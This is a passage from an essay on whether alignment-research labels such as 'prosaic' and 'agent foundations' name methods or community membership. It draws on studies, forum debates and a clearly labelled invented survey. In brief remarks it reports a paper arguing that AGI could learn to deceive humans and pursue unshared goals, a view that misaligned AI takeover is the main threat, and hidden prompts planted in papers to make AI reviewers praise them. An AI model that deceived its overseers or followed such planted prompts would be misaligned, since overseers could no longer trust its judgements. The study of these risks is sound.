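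The way the meaning changed is better evidence for the membership view. When members of the community took up probes and similar tools, they kept calling their own work "mech interp" rather than reserving the name for reverse-engineering, which acquired an extra adjective. Similarly, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more direct work on safety problems. It acknowledged that its new scope included much that was not mechanistic interpretability, but still introduced itself as the mechanistic interpretability team. The team evidently knew which method the term described, and its name had come to identify the people.

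Some researchers have tried to restore a strict definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers the idea that a science is whatever its scientists do, but chooses a technical definition instead. On this definition, a mechanistic explanation must be about the model itself, refer to what is really inside it, trace a causal process from end to end, and be open to refutation. The definition shows that "mechanistic" can still name a method, but it is a proposal about how people should use the word. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

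### The four senses applied to the alignment labels

Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper covers only the word "mechanistic", so extending their scheme to "prosaic", "agent foundations" or "worst-case" is an analogy. The technical senses of these labels come fairly directly from the founding texts, but the cultural senses are guesses at what each label would mean if it had changed the way "mechanistic" did.

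| Label | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic | Alignment of AGI that needs no new idea about intelligence | Any alignment work on today's neural networks | Work by Christiano's circle and the companies' safety teams | All current alignment research |
| Agent foundations | The formal problems on MIRI's agenda | Any theory of agents, goals and reasoning | Work by people associated with MIRI | Any alignment research without experiments |
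| Worst-case | Methods that survive every plausible counterexample | Any work that plans for adversaries or rare disasters | Work by ARC, Redwood Research and people close to them | All alignment research, as opposed to ordinary machine learning |

Of the labels, "prosaic" comes closest to fitting this view. Ngo complained that people misread the word as describing the researcher's method, and that misreading is already a step towards the broad technical sense. He goes further in his history, *What just happened?*, where he describes a group's loyalties more than its forecasts. He writes that prosaic alignment degenerated into a paradigm whose members accepted almost any argument for building AI systems or allying with AI companies, so long as the argument appealed to good consequences.

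The broad cultural sense of "prosaic" hasn't caught on, though, and Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation suggests why. NLP researchers had something to gain from calling their work "mechanistic", but a professor who trains language models to follow people's preferences gains neither students nor grants by calling her work "prosaic", and the word is faintly insulting.

"Agent foundations" is a good fit for the narrow cultural sense, in which a label marks membership in a community. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists also develop theories of how an ideal agent should decide, and this work counts as agent foundations in the broad technical sense. But it would be odd to call a philosopher's paper on decision theory "agent foundations" unless she also talked to people around MIRI.

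This view is compatible with MIRI's use of the label in 2016 to distinguish between kinds of work by its own researchers. On this view, a university economist who does similar mathematics lacks the label because she has no connection to the community. The same word can therefore indicate method among insiders and membership when someone compares insiders with outsiders.

The membership view is least convincing for "worst-case", which computer scientists have used for decades to analyse how long a program might take to run. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the term in this ordinary sense. Navaie, who is at Lancaster University, contrasts mainstream AI, which optimises average performance, with alignment, which has to limit the worst outcomes. He takes his model of good practice from aviation and nuclear engineering, where engineers would understand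 the term without having heard of ARC.

However, "worst-case" may describe what alignment research in general aspires to more than what it does. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for worst-case or adversarial results and found them in four. The sample was small, so the margin of error runs from about 17% to 69%, and Navaie was the only judge. If the true figure is near 40%, applying the label to all alignment researchers would describe a value the community professes, but it wouldn't fit most of the papers.

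### AI safety as an epistemic culture

Labels can mark membership only if there is a community to belong to. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argue that AI safety is one, an epistemic culture with its own ways of producing and accepting knowledge. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had noticed a tight cluster of people with these interests at AI events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She and her colleagues began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the cluster's causes.

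They first trace the three ideas that brought several communities together, which are effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. They then examine four places where the community passes on its ideas and produces new ones:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of how AI will develop
- safety research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that the overlapping groups have merged into a single community, and that its recruitment and its research sustain each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a student society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and follows debates on the forums. These persuade her to make a career of reducing risks from AI, so she takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in the evenings she reads safety papers that other members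 post on the same forums. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that people who want to evaluate the community's claims need to understand the culture behind them, especially now that members work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations. They don't argue that the community's beliefs are false.

The imaginary student shows how a method label could become a membership label without anyone intending it. She would learn words like "prosaic" from the same people who taught her which problems mattered and told her where to apply for jobs. A student who reached similar research through an ordinary doctorate would be less likely to come across the words.

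Ahmed also describes people who belong to the community without accepting all its ideas. She told Hendrix that even before the study she used to meet people in effective altruist merchandise who would say, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Some computer science professors took part without joining. They accepted money from Bankman-Fried's fund to free themselves from teaching for a semester and, according to Ahmed, thought of it as just another grant.

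The study is limited as evidence about labels because it covers how the community develops and maintains itself, not how its members choose their words. It also deliberately leaves out any in-depth examination of neighbouring communities, so it can't show that AI safety is more closely knit than, say, the AI ethics researchers who often oppose it. Princeton CITP, a research centre on information technology policy, advertised a talk in which Ahmed would present this study alongside another, on the daily work of alignment researchers. The second study might be more useful for testing method labels, because it is about what people do.

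The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, for which the contributors reviewed one another's work. One of the editors, Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had wanted a supportive process because earlier reviewers had objected to the papers as negative or too sweeping about people in computing. He may be right about those reviewers, but the most detailed study of an insular research community was still reviewed in a rather insular way.

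Almost no one in AI safety replied directly to the paper. When a reader linked to it on LessWrong, the few comments were about its presentation, and one commenter complained of trouble finding the main point. Two works from 2024 serve as replies, although only one mentions the paper.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong, and what the community should do. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. This is evidence against a community with clearly defined shared beliefs, but much weaker evidence against there being a community at all, since Ahmed's acquaintances who wore its merchandise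 also disagreed with its ideas.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cites the study and agrees that there is a community. A law professor who also directs a centre on law and AI risk, he thinks that shared concerns hold it together and that nobody can define it precisely. He argues that critics can't easily dismiss it as insular, because its members come from many countries and professions and some of them build AI for a living. His evidence is weaker than it seems, because he supports his case with people in other fields who have raised similar doubts without calling themselves members, and including everyone who agrees with a community will make it look diverse. Frazier's looser definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "AI safety", under which anyone who works on making AI safe would count.

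In practice, many people who try to prevent harm from AI aren't counted as members of the AI safety community. Someone who studies whether a hiring system discriminates against women is trying to prevent such harm, but people usually call her work AI ethics. Ahmed and her colleagues describe safety practitioners as generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes this description as evidence of a common conception of the field, and argues against drawing a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks. The same word can also mean different things in different subfields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) observes that subfields often share terms, including "alignment", but differ in motivation and scope.

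Outside critics tend to see AI safety researchers as one group, whatever their methodological labels. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on racism and AI safety, cites Ahmed and her colleagues for the claim that researchers in alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance form a single epistemic community, with shared commitments and methods and overlapping funders. An agent foundations theorist and a prosaic experimenter who have argued for years would both dispute that they share methods.

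### Ngo's "social cluster"

Ngo, an insider, reached a similar conclusion about "AI safety". In *What just happened?* he writes that he tried for some time to rescue the distinction between alignment research and research that makes AI more capable, then gave up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry. He adds in a parenthesis that "AI safety" is an even worse term, "mainly useful for describing a social cluster".

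Ngo's evidence is mostly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers who cared about alignment developed it for language models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They first built larger language models and then added the feedback training, and each time this helped to produce a commercial chatbot. DeepMind's paper on its version had "alignment" in the title. Ngo finds very little to distinguish OpenAI's papers from the work of a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI. If he is right, you couldn't identify alignment research without knowing who ran the experiments and what they said the experiments were for.

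Someone who sees the labels as research bets can reply that a bet includes the purpose of the experiments, so two people can run the same experiment as part of different plans. These researchers presented feedback training as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Ngo answers that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. A label for a plan is still a method label, but after some years without the next step it becomes less and less informative about what a person does.

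On Ngo's account, "AI safety" became a social term by losing its content, as people kept calling themselves AI safety researchers while their standards for what counted fell. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a similar process, although "mechanistic" has kept more of its technical meaning. Ngo gives his own judgement, without measurements, in an essay written to persuade people to distance themselves from the field. He does know the people concerned, having worked at two of the three companies.

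He also tends to describe the field through its groups. His history covers the companies one at a time. He calls the approach he is criticising "pragmatic alignment", and defines it as a "whole complex of people" who accepted arguments from good consequences and almost never objected when others misused them. Discussing the guest list of a summit, he sorted the field into Pause AI, MIRI, academic machine-learning and sociopolitical safety clusters, and named one or two prominent critics from each. Two of the clusters are named after organisations (Pause AI is a campaign group) and two after kinds of work. None is called "prosaic" or "worst-case".

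This gives the membership view some support, but Ngo was classifying the people on a guest list to work out whether the summit had invited a wide enough range of thinkers. When he writes about the research he favours, he uses "agent foundations" as a label for a method.

### Jargon in other fields

Every specialty has its own vocabulary, and people outside AI safety don't usually regard this as a sign of anything. You could guess a cardiologist's profession from hearing her say "infarct", but she and her colleagues use the word because they treat infarcts. Likewise, if alignment researchers are the people who do alignment research, their vocabulary will correlate with membership in their community even if every term is purely technical.

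This reply is correct as far as it goes, so a correlation between words and communities is only weak evidence for the membership view. Cases in which two communities do the same work are more informative. For example, a statistician and a machine-learning researcher might fit the same model to the same data, but the statistician would call the inputs covariates and the researcher would call them features. Their choice of words would reflect their departments more than their models. Membership labels like these are common in respectable fields, which is no reason to think that AI safety lacks them.

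The history of "mechanistic" is harder to explain as ordinary jargon, because some researchers took the word from another group to describe work they already did, after students started asking for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that their field has a history of vague terms, but they think "mechanistic" stands out because it exposes a cultural divide. Because of that divide, researchers on one side also spent time on results that the other side had already published.

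Transformer's article on the field's insularity acknowledges that silos, gatekeeping and tribalism are common side effects of expertise, but calls AI safety "especially walled off, intentionally so". Its example is the Alignment Forum, where new members need significant trust from existing members, which they can earn by posting a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say that doing alignment research professionally is not enough. By contrast, a surgeon can get a medical licence through training and examinations without having met the other surgeons in town.

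The two interpretability communities have been drawing closer. Researchers from the older, NLP community now often speak at the newer one's meetings, and the newer community has started submitting to general machine-learning conferences, though much less to specialised NLP ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe still found differences in the two groups' research interests. The NLP researchers make more use of linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, while the newer community has concentrated on circuits and quickly takes up Anthropic's publications. A reader could therefore make a fair guess at a paper's community from its content alone, though knowing who wrote it would improve the guess.

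## How to tell a method label from a membership label

A researcher who calls her work "agent foundations" probably reads the Alignment Forum, which could be explained by the label naming either a method or membership in a community. To tell which it names, you need situations where the two views lead you to expect different things, and there are at least three.

| Question | Method label | Membership label |
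|---|---|---|
| Do people from different communities who do the same work use the word equally often? | Yes | No, one community uses it more |
| When does a researcher change her label? | When she changes project | When she changes employer and friends |
| Do readers give the same paper the same label whoever wrote it? | Yes | No, it depends on the author |

### Comparing people who do the same work

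As an invented example, suppose you survey 200 researchers, of whom 100 learned the subject on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and 100 learned it during a doctorate in machine learning. Of the forum-trained researchers, 68 call their work "agent foundations", compared with 32 of the ML-trained researchers. This difference in labels might reflect a difference in work rather than community membership, because 80 of the forum-trained researchers study agency mathematically and only 20 of the ML-trained ones do.

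Here are two ways the answers could break down.

| Group | People | Use the label in Case A | Use the label in Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum-trained, study agency | 80 | 64 (80%) | 56 (70%) |
| Forum-trained, study something else | 20 | 4 (20%) | 12 (60%) |
| All forum-trained | 100 | 68 | 68 |
| ML-trained, study agency | 20 | 16 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
| ML-trained, study something else | 80 | 16 (20%) | 24 (30%) |
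| All ML-trained | 100 | 32 | 32 |

In Case A, training makes no difference among people who work on the same topic. In Case B, training makes a difference of 30 percentage points whatever the topic, and the topic makes a difference of 10. The totals are identical, so you couldn't distinguish the two cases with a survey that asked only about training and labels.

The 36-point gap between the communities has different sources in the two cases. The share of people who study agency is 60 points higher among the forum-trained. In Case A, studying agency raises the chance of using the label by 60 points, which accounts for the whole gap (60% of 60 is 36). In Case B, it raises the chance by 10 points, which accounts for 6 points of the gap, and training accounts for the other 30.

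Suppose you had to guess whether each researcher uses the label. In Case A, you would be right about 160 of the 200 if you knew their topics and 136 if you knew their training. In Case B, those numbers would be 128 and 136. Training is the slightly better guide in Case B, so "agent foundations" is narrowly a label of community membership there. In a survey that left out training, it would look like a method label, because 64% of the people who study agency in Case B use it and only 36% of the others do.

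Most of the evidence comes from people who are unusual for their community, and there may not be many of them. If the survey found 20 ML-trained researchers who study agency and 40% of them used the label, the margin of error would be about 21 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish 40% from 80%. If it found only five, those percentages would be two people and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

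### When the community chooses the topic

Even a clear result like Case A doesn't show why the forum-trained researchers became interested in agency. They may have been interested before they had heard of LessWrong, or they may have become interested because the people they admired there were. In the second case, the community influenced the label through the topic, and comparing only people with the same topic would put the community's effect at zero when it was really 36 points. This worry is realistic if Ahmed and her colleagues are right that recruitment and research in AI safety reinforce each other.

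A funder in Case A can rely on the label to know what sort of work she is paying for, however the researchers came to do it. But she can't conclude from the label that the community had no influence on them. To find out whether it did, she would need to know what they wanted to work on before they joined, which she might learn from their old applications to training programmes.

Some of the ML-trained researchers who study agency may have become interested in it by reading the Alignment Forum during their doctorates. If so, they belong to the forum community in every way except training, and Case A partly compares that community with itself. A good survey would therefore ask what people read and whom they talk to, as well as where they trained.

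### What counts as the same work

The comparison also depends on how finely you sort the work. Particle physics and molecular biology are both experimental sciences, but the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina found in *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* that their researchers meant different things by "empirical". In many fields a careful measurement is a result, but the particle physicists she studied told her that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves".

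For example, the physicists wanted to know the strength of the force that holds quarks together. They counted how often collisions produced a certain particle with a jet of debris and how often without one, and took the ratio of the two counts. They then simulated their detector and calculated what the ratio would be for different strengths of the force. Their answer was the strength at which the calculated ratio matched the measured one.

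Researchers who study agency could differ in a similar way. One might consider her work finished when she has proved a theorem, while another might first want to see the predicted behaviour in a trained network. Suppose that in Case B, 56 of the 80 forum-trained researchers who study agency stop at the theorem, as do 8 of the 20 ML-trained ones, and that these are exactly the people who use the label. Then, among researchers who study agency, the label matches a standard of evidence perfectly, and training seems to have an effect because the work was sorted only by topic. Sorting by topic alone would be useless for "worst-case", which is itself a standard.

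You can also sort the papers too finely. An epistemic culture is partly a set of standards, so a detailed enough description of someone's standards will identify her community, leaving no difference between communities to find. The best you can do is decide in advance which differences in the work matter and have someone sort the papers without seeing the authors' names or the labels.

### When people move

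Following researchers over time avoids some of these problems, because each person is compared with their earlier self. But people often change their work and their community at the same time. Someone who leaves a university for Redwood Research gets a new project, new colleagues and new reading within a month, so a new label could reflect either the method or the membership.

The useful cases are those like Christiano's, in which the work changes and the friends stay the same, or the reverse.

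MIRI's move into policy and communication in 2024 created another opportunity to tell the two kinds of label apart. A LessWrong post, *A genealogy of AI safety*, lists 323 events in the field from 2005 to June 2026. MIRI's move is the last one it records for agent foundations, but its compiler finds that people are still publishing papers in the area. Some of these researchers presumably work on much the same problems for new employers. If they still call their work "agent foundations", that would be evidence against the view that the label depends on the employer. It would be weaker evidence on whether the label depends on friendships, because they may have kept the same friends.

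The compiler's paper count can't distinguish a method label from a membership label. He counts interpretability papers using search terms, and if he counted agent foundations papers the same way, he would miss researchers who still do that work but no longer use its terms.

The order of events matters too. If a researcher joins a new group in January and starts a new kind of project in June, it would help to know when she changed her label. Labels can also affect whom people know. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) examines biologists who simulate many interacting individuals, such as cells. It finds largely separate communities with different terminology, and suggests that the terminology may help keep them apart by making it harder to find one another's papers. Someone who adopts the word "prosaic" may meet others who use it because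 they can now find her.

### The same paper by someone else

Researchers may describe their work by its content while others describe it by the researchers' affiliation. To test this, you could write an abstract for a paper about agency, tell half of your readers that the author works at MIRI and the other half that she works in an economics department, and ask them what kind of research it is. Economists have similarly tested employers for discrimination by sending out identical CVs under different names. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the labels in AI safety. It might well find that affiliation affects the answers, since Navaie reports that Ahmed and her colleagues found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

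Some historical cases can serve as rough substitutes. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, describes how anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept out the phrenologists, who claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. George Combe, the most prominent local phrenologist, could not get a university chair or a phrenology section at the British Association. Physiological psychologists nevertheless took up some ideas of phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall. These ideas counted as science only when they came from people other than Combe. But the psychologists took only some of Gall's ideas, so this wasn't quite the same work under another name.

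Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a more recent case. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and says the number grew because the technique had stopped being a safety topic and become standard practice. The technique was much the same when it lost the safety label, but far more people were using it, and many of them may simply have wanted better chatbots.

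### Different words for different rivals

Gieryn calls what the anatomists did boundary-work. Scientists do it when they credit science with selected characteristics to distinguish it from something else. The characteristics they choose depend on what they are distinguishing science from.

Gieryn's best example is John Tyndall, a Victorian scientist who gave public lectures and wanted more money for research. Religion and engineering both stood in his way. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he called science practical and said it stuck to observable facts. When he compared it with engineering, he called it theoretical, said it looked for causes nobody could see, and said that asking about its practical value was like asking about the practical value of the *Iliad*. Science is both practical and theoretical, so Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith for choosing whichever true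 description worked better against each rival.

Tyndall's descriptions changed while his work, his employer and his friends stayed the same. A researcher in agent foundations might likewise tell an experimentalist that she proves theorems and tell a mathematician that she works on AI safety. If you compared the two conversations, you might mistake the change of audience for a change of label. To avoid this, you would need to compare descriptions written for the same readers, such as successive versions of her profile on the same site.

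Gieryn says scientists no doubt also use boundary-work to separate specialties and theoretical orientations within science, but he doesn't study an example. MIRI's retitling of its older agenda in 2016 might be one. Its two agendas did differ, so boundary-work can produce a good method label.

### Which data exist

Some researchers have measured communities, and others have measured content. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept the 6,442 that concerned AI safety or AI ethics. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. But they assigned papers to fields by counting matches with two lists of keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. Because this method groups authors by their vocabulary, the data can't show whether an author's group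 predicts her vocabulary. They also left out preprints that never reached one of the conferences, which probably removed much of the older community's work.

Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *False memories to fake news*, a study of the word "misinformation". They took 13,339 academic papers from 2011 to 2023, linked any two that shared an author, with weaker links for papers with many authors, and looked for clusters. One cluster belonged to psychologists who study how misleading information can distort an eyewitness's memory, and other large clusters came to focus on falsehoods on social media. You can therefore make a fair guess at what an author means by the word from her cluster.

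This method would work well for finding the communities in AI safety, but Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues collected only papers that used the word. In the invented survey, that would be like interviewing only the 100 people who say "agent foundations". In Case A, you would learn that 64 of them were forum-trained and studied agency, but not that another 16 people like them used a different word, so you couldn't calculate any of the percentages.

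One team has grouped alignment papers and forum posts by the similarity of their text. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how familiar they were with safety research and what they thought of its concerns, and grouped them as safety researchers, academics or people in industry. In *Expert Survey* (2025), experts rated areas of safety research and disagreed widely about several of the theoretical ones, especially about how much progress was possible. If "agent foundations" names a bet on theory, people who use the label should be more optimistic about theory than colleagues from the same community who don't. A survey could check this by adding one question about what respondents call their own work.

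Nobody seems to have recorded the labels, work and communities of the same researchers over several years. Old profile pages and author biographies would supply many of the labels, and co-authorship would roughly show the communities. Somebody would then have to read the papers with names and labels removed, and find enough ML-trained researchers who study agency to fill the smallest row of the table.

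## Forum posts and conference papers

Nobody has run the full survey, but published work can be compared, and much alignment research appears either on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum or at machine-learning conferences. If "prosaic" and "agent foundations" are membership labels, they should be common on the forums and rare in conference papers about the same kind of work. However, forums and conferences also favour different kinds of work, which could itself affect how often the labels appear.

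### Posting on a forum

A LessWrong post appears as soon as its author publishes it. Anyone interested can comment, and the author can correct the post afterwards, but most of the attention goes to a few posts. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* (2026), written by the founders of a new journal, argues that only the most popular work on the forums gets a careful expert reading, and that universities give experts no credit for providing one.

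The Alignment Forum is harder to get into. According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, about 50 to 100 members could post without review. They worked at organisations such as MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and ARC, or with people who did. Members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum, so admitting someone means trusting her judgement as well as her research. The usual way in was to write posts that members kept promoting. Anyone else could submit a post and get a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if the moderators rejected it. Meanwhile, the post appeared on LessWrong, where the moderators could see whether members were discussing it.

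The Alignment Forum's membership system can shut out people who do relevant work. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* was written by one of two people whose joint summaries of 70 interpretability papers appeared on the forum. The moderators had refused this person membership, after a process the person considered long and opaque, so the person couldn't answer comments on the summaries. A member of the forum's team replied under the post that they basically never invited anyone without a lot of trust and a long track record. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator planned to judge candidates by whether their comments were reliably worth promoting, but found it hard to say what made a comment helpful.

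Admission to the Alignment Forum depends on trust, so its membership list is a fair approximation of a community. If the label "agent foundations" appeared mostly there, its users would mostly be people who know one another's work, as either view of the label would predict.

The forum's own team didn't always use the method labels. During the open beta in 2018, it asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). The two most popular kinds were theoretical research "typical of MIRI or CHAI", which scored 4.4, and machine-learning research "typical of OpenAI or DeepMind's safety teams", which scored 4.2. CHAI is Russell's centre at Berkeley. The team named employers rather than using the labels "agent foundations" and "prosaic", presumably because it expected users to find the employers' names clearer.

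### Getting a paper into a conference

The large machine-learning conferences each have a yearly deadline. Several anonymous reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers themselves, summarise and criticise each paper. The authors reply, an area chair oversees the discussion, and the conference accepts or rejects the paper. Researchers whose papers are accepted then present them, mostly as posters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in work on the newest AI models is like three years anywhere else. Researchers at AI companies may also need their employer's permission to submit.

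An accepted paper helps its author get jobs and grants, which a forum post rarely does. Acceptance doesn't guarantee that anyone read the paper carefully, though. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly leave it to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned the practice on its ethics page and has also banned authors from retaliating with hidden prompts that tell a chatbot to praise the paper.

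Conference reviewers tend to want experiments, preferably with better scores on a well-known benchmark. Work on concepts and definitions seldom has either. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, argues that AGI trained with today's methods could learn to deceive humans and pursue goals that people don't share. One conference reportedly rejected the paper as too speculative, and ICLR published it in 2024.

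Ngo has written for the forums for years, and the paper is about what forum readers would call prosaic AGI, but its title uses "deep learning", the ordinary name for training large neural networks. A machine-learning researcher can learn from that term roughly what a reader of the Alignment Forum learns from "prosaic", without having to know Christiano's essay. If other authors also change their labels for conference reviewers, a search of conference papers for "prosaic" would miss some work by people who use the word elsewhere.

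### Krueger's argument for writing papers

In 2023 David Krueger, who was then at Cambridge, published a LessWrong post that condensed several conversations he had had with safety researchers outside universities. He had urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to ML venues. They gave him three reasons for not doing so, which Transformer quotes:

1. Everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.
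2. They didn't know how to write machine-learning papers.
3. They were too busy, and nobody wanted to.

Krueger replied that strangers might have useful expertise and that machine-learning researchers were becoming much more interested in safety. He argued that people who didn't know how to write papers could learn or hire help. If nobody wanted to, the problem was incentives, and funders should pay only for research that outsiders could read.

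He also suggested, in what he called a cynical thought, that not publishing creates a moat around your research, because people who want to work on the subject have to come and talk to you, and nobody more skilled refutes or outdoes you. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

Krueger's reasons went beyond scientific etiquette. He said in an interview that he doubts technical work can ever make AI safe enough, so at some point people will have to agree not to build certain systems. He thinks such an agreement needs broad support, in universities and elsewhere, from more than the people who are already convinced.

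The most substantial objection in the comments came from a researcher who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. He thought that for some projects, getting the results into a conference would halve the research that got done, or worse if reviewers' tastes changed what people worked on. He said that climate modellers should spend most of their time improving climate models with other climate modellers, in their own jargon. He expected people such as Krueger, who worry about AI risk and work in computer science departments, to spread the good ideas there anyway. He also believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas through his posts and conversations than would have known them through papers. When he read a neuroscience paper closely and contacted its author, the author sometimes said he might be its first careful reader apart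 from close collaborators and the referees.

Another commenter replied that researchers who reason this way leave out most of the benefit, because a paper mainly helps its readers. Suppose that writing a paper takes four weeks and eventually saves its author one week, but also saves twenty strangers two working days each. The readers save eight weeks between them, which more than makes up for the author's net loss of three. Researchers who consider only their own time will therefore publish too little.

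This is a good argument if the twenty strangers exist. The first commenter doubted it, at least for technical work that only a few specialists could use. Nobody in the exchange had figures on how many outsiders would read such papers, and the number probably varies by subject.

One commenter had shown forum posts to people working in machine learning. A typical response was that they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Another was that the post had too little connection to code or mathematics for them to judge it, or even to call it wrong. A different commenter, who worked in mainstream machine-learning research, disliked much about academic writing but found LessWrong research even harder to follow.

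Krueger's proposal about funding was less well received. One reader pointed out that thousands of researchers already receive money on condition that they publish, and asked what a dozen more would change. His claim that forum posts create a moat, which protects researchers from competition, was even less popular. Readers objected that anyone can read a forum post for free, whereas many journals charge. They offered the simpler explanation that writing for academic reviewers is boring, so people exaggerate how much time it would take. Krueger answered that he was describing an effect and that, whatever their motives, researchers who avoid competition have less reason to write clearly.

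The conversations are Krueger's own stylised recollection, so they can't show how common each reason was. But the first reason would explain a good deal about vocabulary, because researchers who already work with everyone they want to talk to never need to replace "agent foundations" with words a stranger would understand. The objection about time leads to the same result, because specialists who save time by writing in jargon will also keep that jargon on the forums. The absence of a label from conference papers would therefore fit both views of what the labels do.

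### Safety research at the conferences

By 2024, a good deal of safety research had reached ML conferences. *You should go to ML conferences*, a LessWrong post from that year, described parts of alignment as "completely mainstream". It judged about one-third of the best-paper awards at ICML relevant to safety or alignment, though a conference gives few such awards and another reader might classify the papers differently. It also noted that hundreds of papers gave safety concerns as part of their motivation.

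The author guessed that conferences offered two to three times as much prosaic safety research as LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar channels. The conference research was harder to find, because a big conference shows thousands of posters. The author would read all the titles in a session, which might cut 600 papers to 60, use the abstracts to cut those to between 12 and 20, and then talk to the presenters.

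In this post, the author uses "prosaic" as a method label, applying it to papers based on their topics. Many of the people who wrote those papers had probably never used the word to describe themselves.

The author also recommended the machine-learning community as a "control group", based on a vague impression that conference researchers reach the forums' conceptual ideas one to five years late and almost never cite them. The author suspected that many of these researchers hadn't heard of the earlier work, though some may find it convenient to claim that a topic is new. NLP researchers, in turn, complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability repeated earlier NLP work without citing it.

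If the impression is right, these rediscoveries would be ideal for comparing people who do the same work in different communities. A researcher could pair each forum idea with the similar conference idea and compare what each author called it. The post made a related proposal, for practical reasons, to turn some forum posts into conference papers and to summarise relevant but "not safety-branded" conference papers for forum readers.

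### Where the words appear

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often conference papers use the terms "prosaic" or "agent foundations". "Agent foundations" would be easy to search for, but "prosaic" is an ordinary English word, so somebody would have to read each result to check whether it referred to Christiano's idea. The count would also mean little without the number of conference papers that cover the same subjects in other words.

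The nearest thing is a study of texts. In 2022 Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment research from the forums and from arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before review. They used a language model to place papers with similar content close together, divided them into five groups, and named the groups:

- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment
- alignment foundations, on the concepts the field needs
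- tool alignment, on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output
- AI governance
- value alignment, on working out what people want

The "alignment foundations" group is close to what forum readers call agent foundations, which suggests that the forum label picks out a recognisable kind of work. No group corresponds to "prosaic". Most work on language models would fall under tool alignment, but much other research on today's methods would fall under agent alignment. We would expect this split if "prosaic" describes a forecast shared by researchers on many subjects. But Kirchner and colleagues named the groups after seeing them, so the names don't show which words the papers contain. Roytburg and Miller's later study of collaboration, which sorted authors by keyword, can't fill this gap because it covered only conference papers.

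According to *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Alignment Forum replaced an earlier site called the Agent Foundations Forum, which began around 2015. The phrase "agent foundations" was therefore probably in use before MIRI put it in the title of its agenda in 2016. When the new site opened in 2018 to people with other approaches, including those at OpenAI and DeepMind, its founders chose a broader name. They seem to have thought that "agent foundations" described a kind of research and no longer covered everyone they wanted to attract.

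### Stricter rules at arXiv

Several commenters on Krueger's post suggested arXiv as a compromise, because people can post work there in the format of a paper without waiting for reviewers. One objected that arXiv's moderators had made it fairly clear they didn't want forum posts. Others thought the moderators had mostly rejected posts that had been hastily converted into papers. One of them had worked on two posts that arXiv accepted after they were thoroughly rewritten and expanded.

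The archive has since become stricter, mainly because of AI-generated text. Late in 2025, its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Papers that report new experiments can still go up before review. The change matters more to forum authors, because many of their best-known pieces argue for a research direction, and the closest academic equivalent is a position paper.

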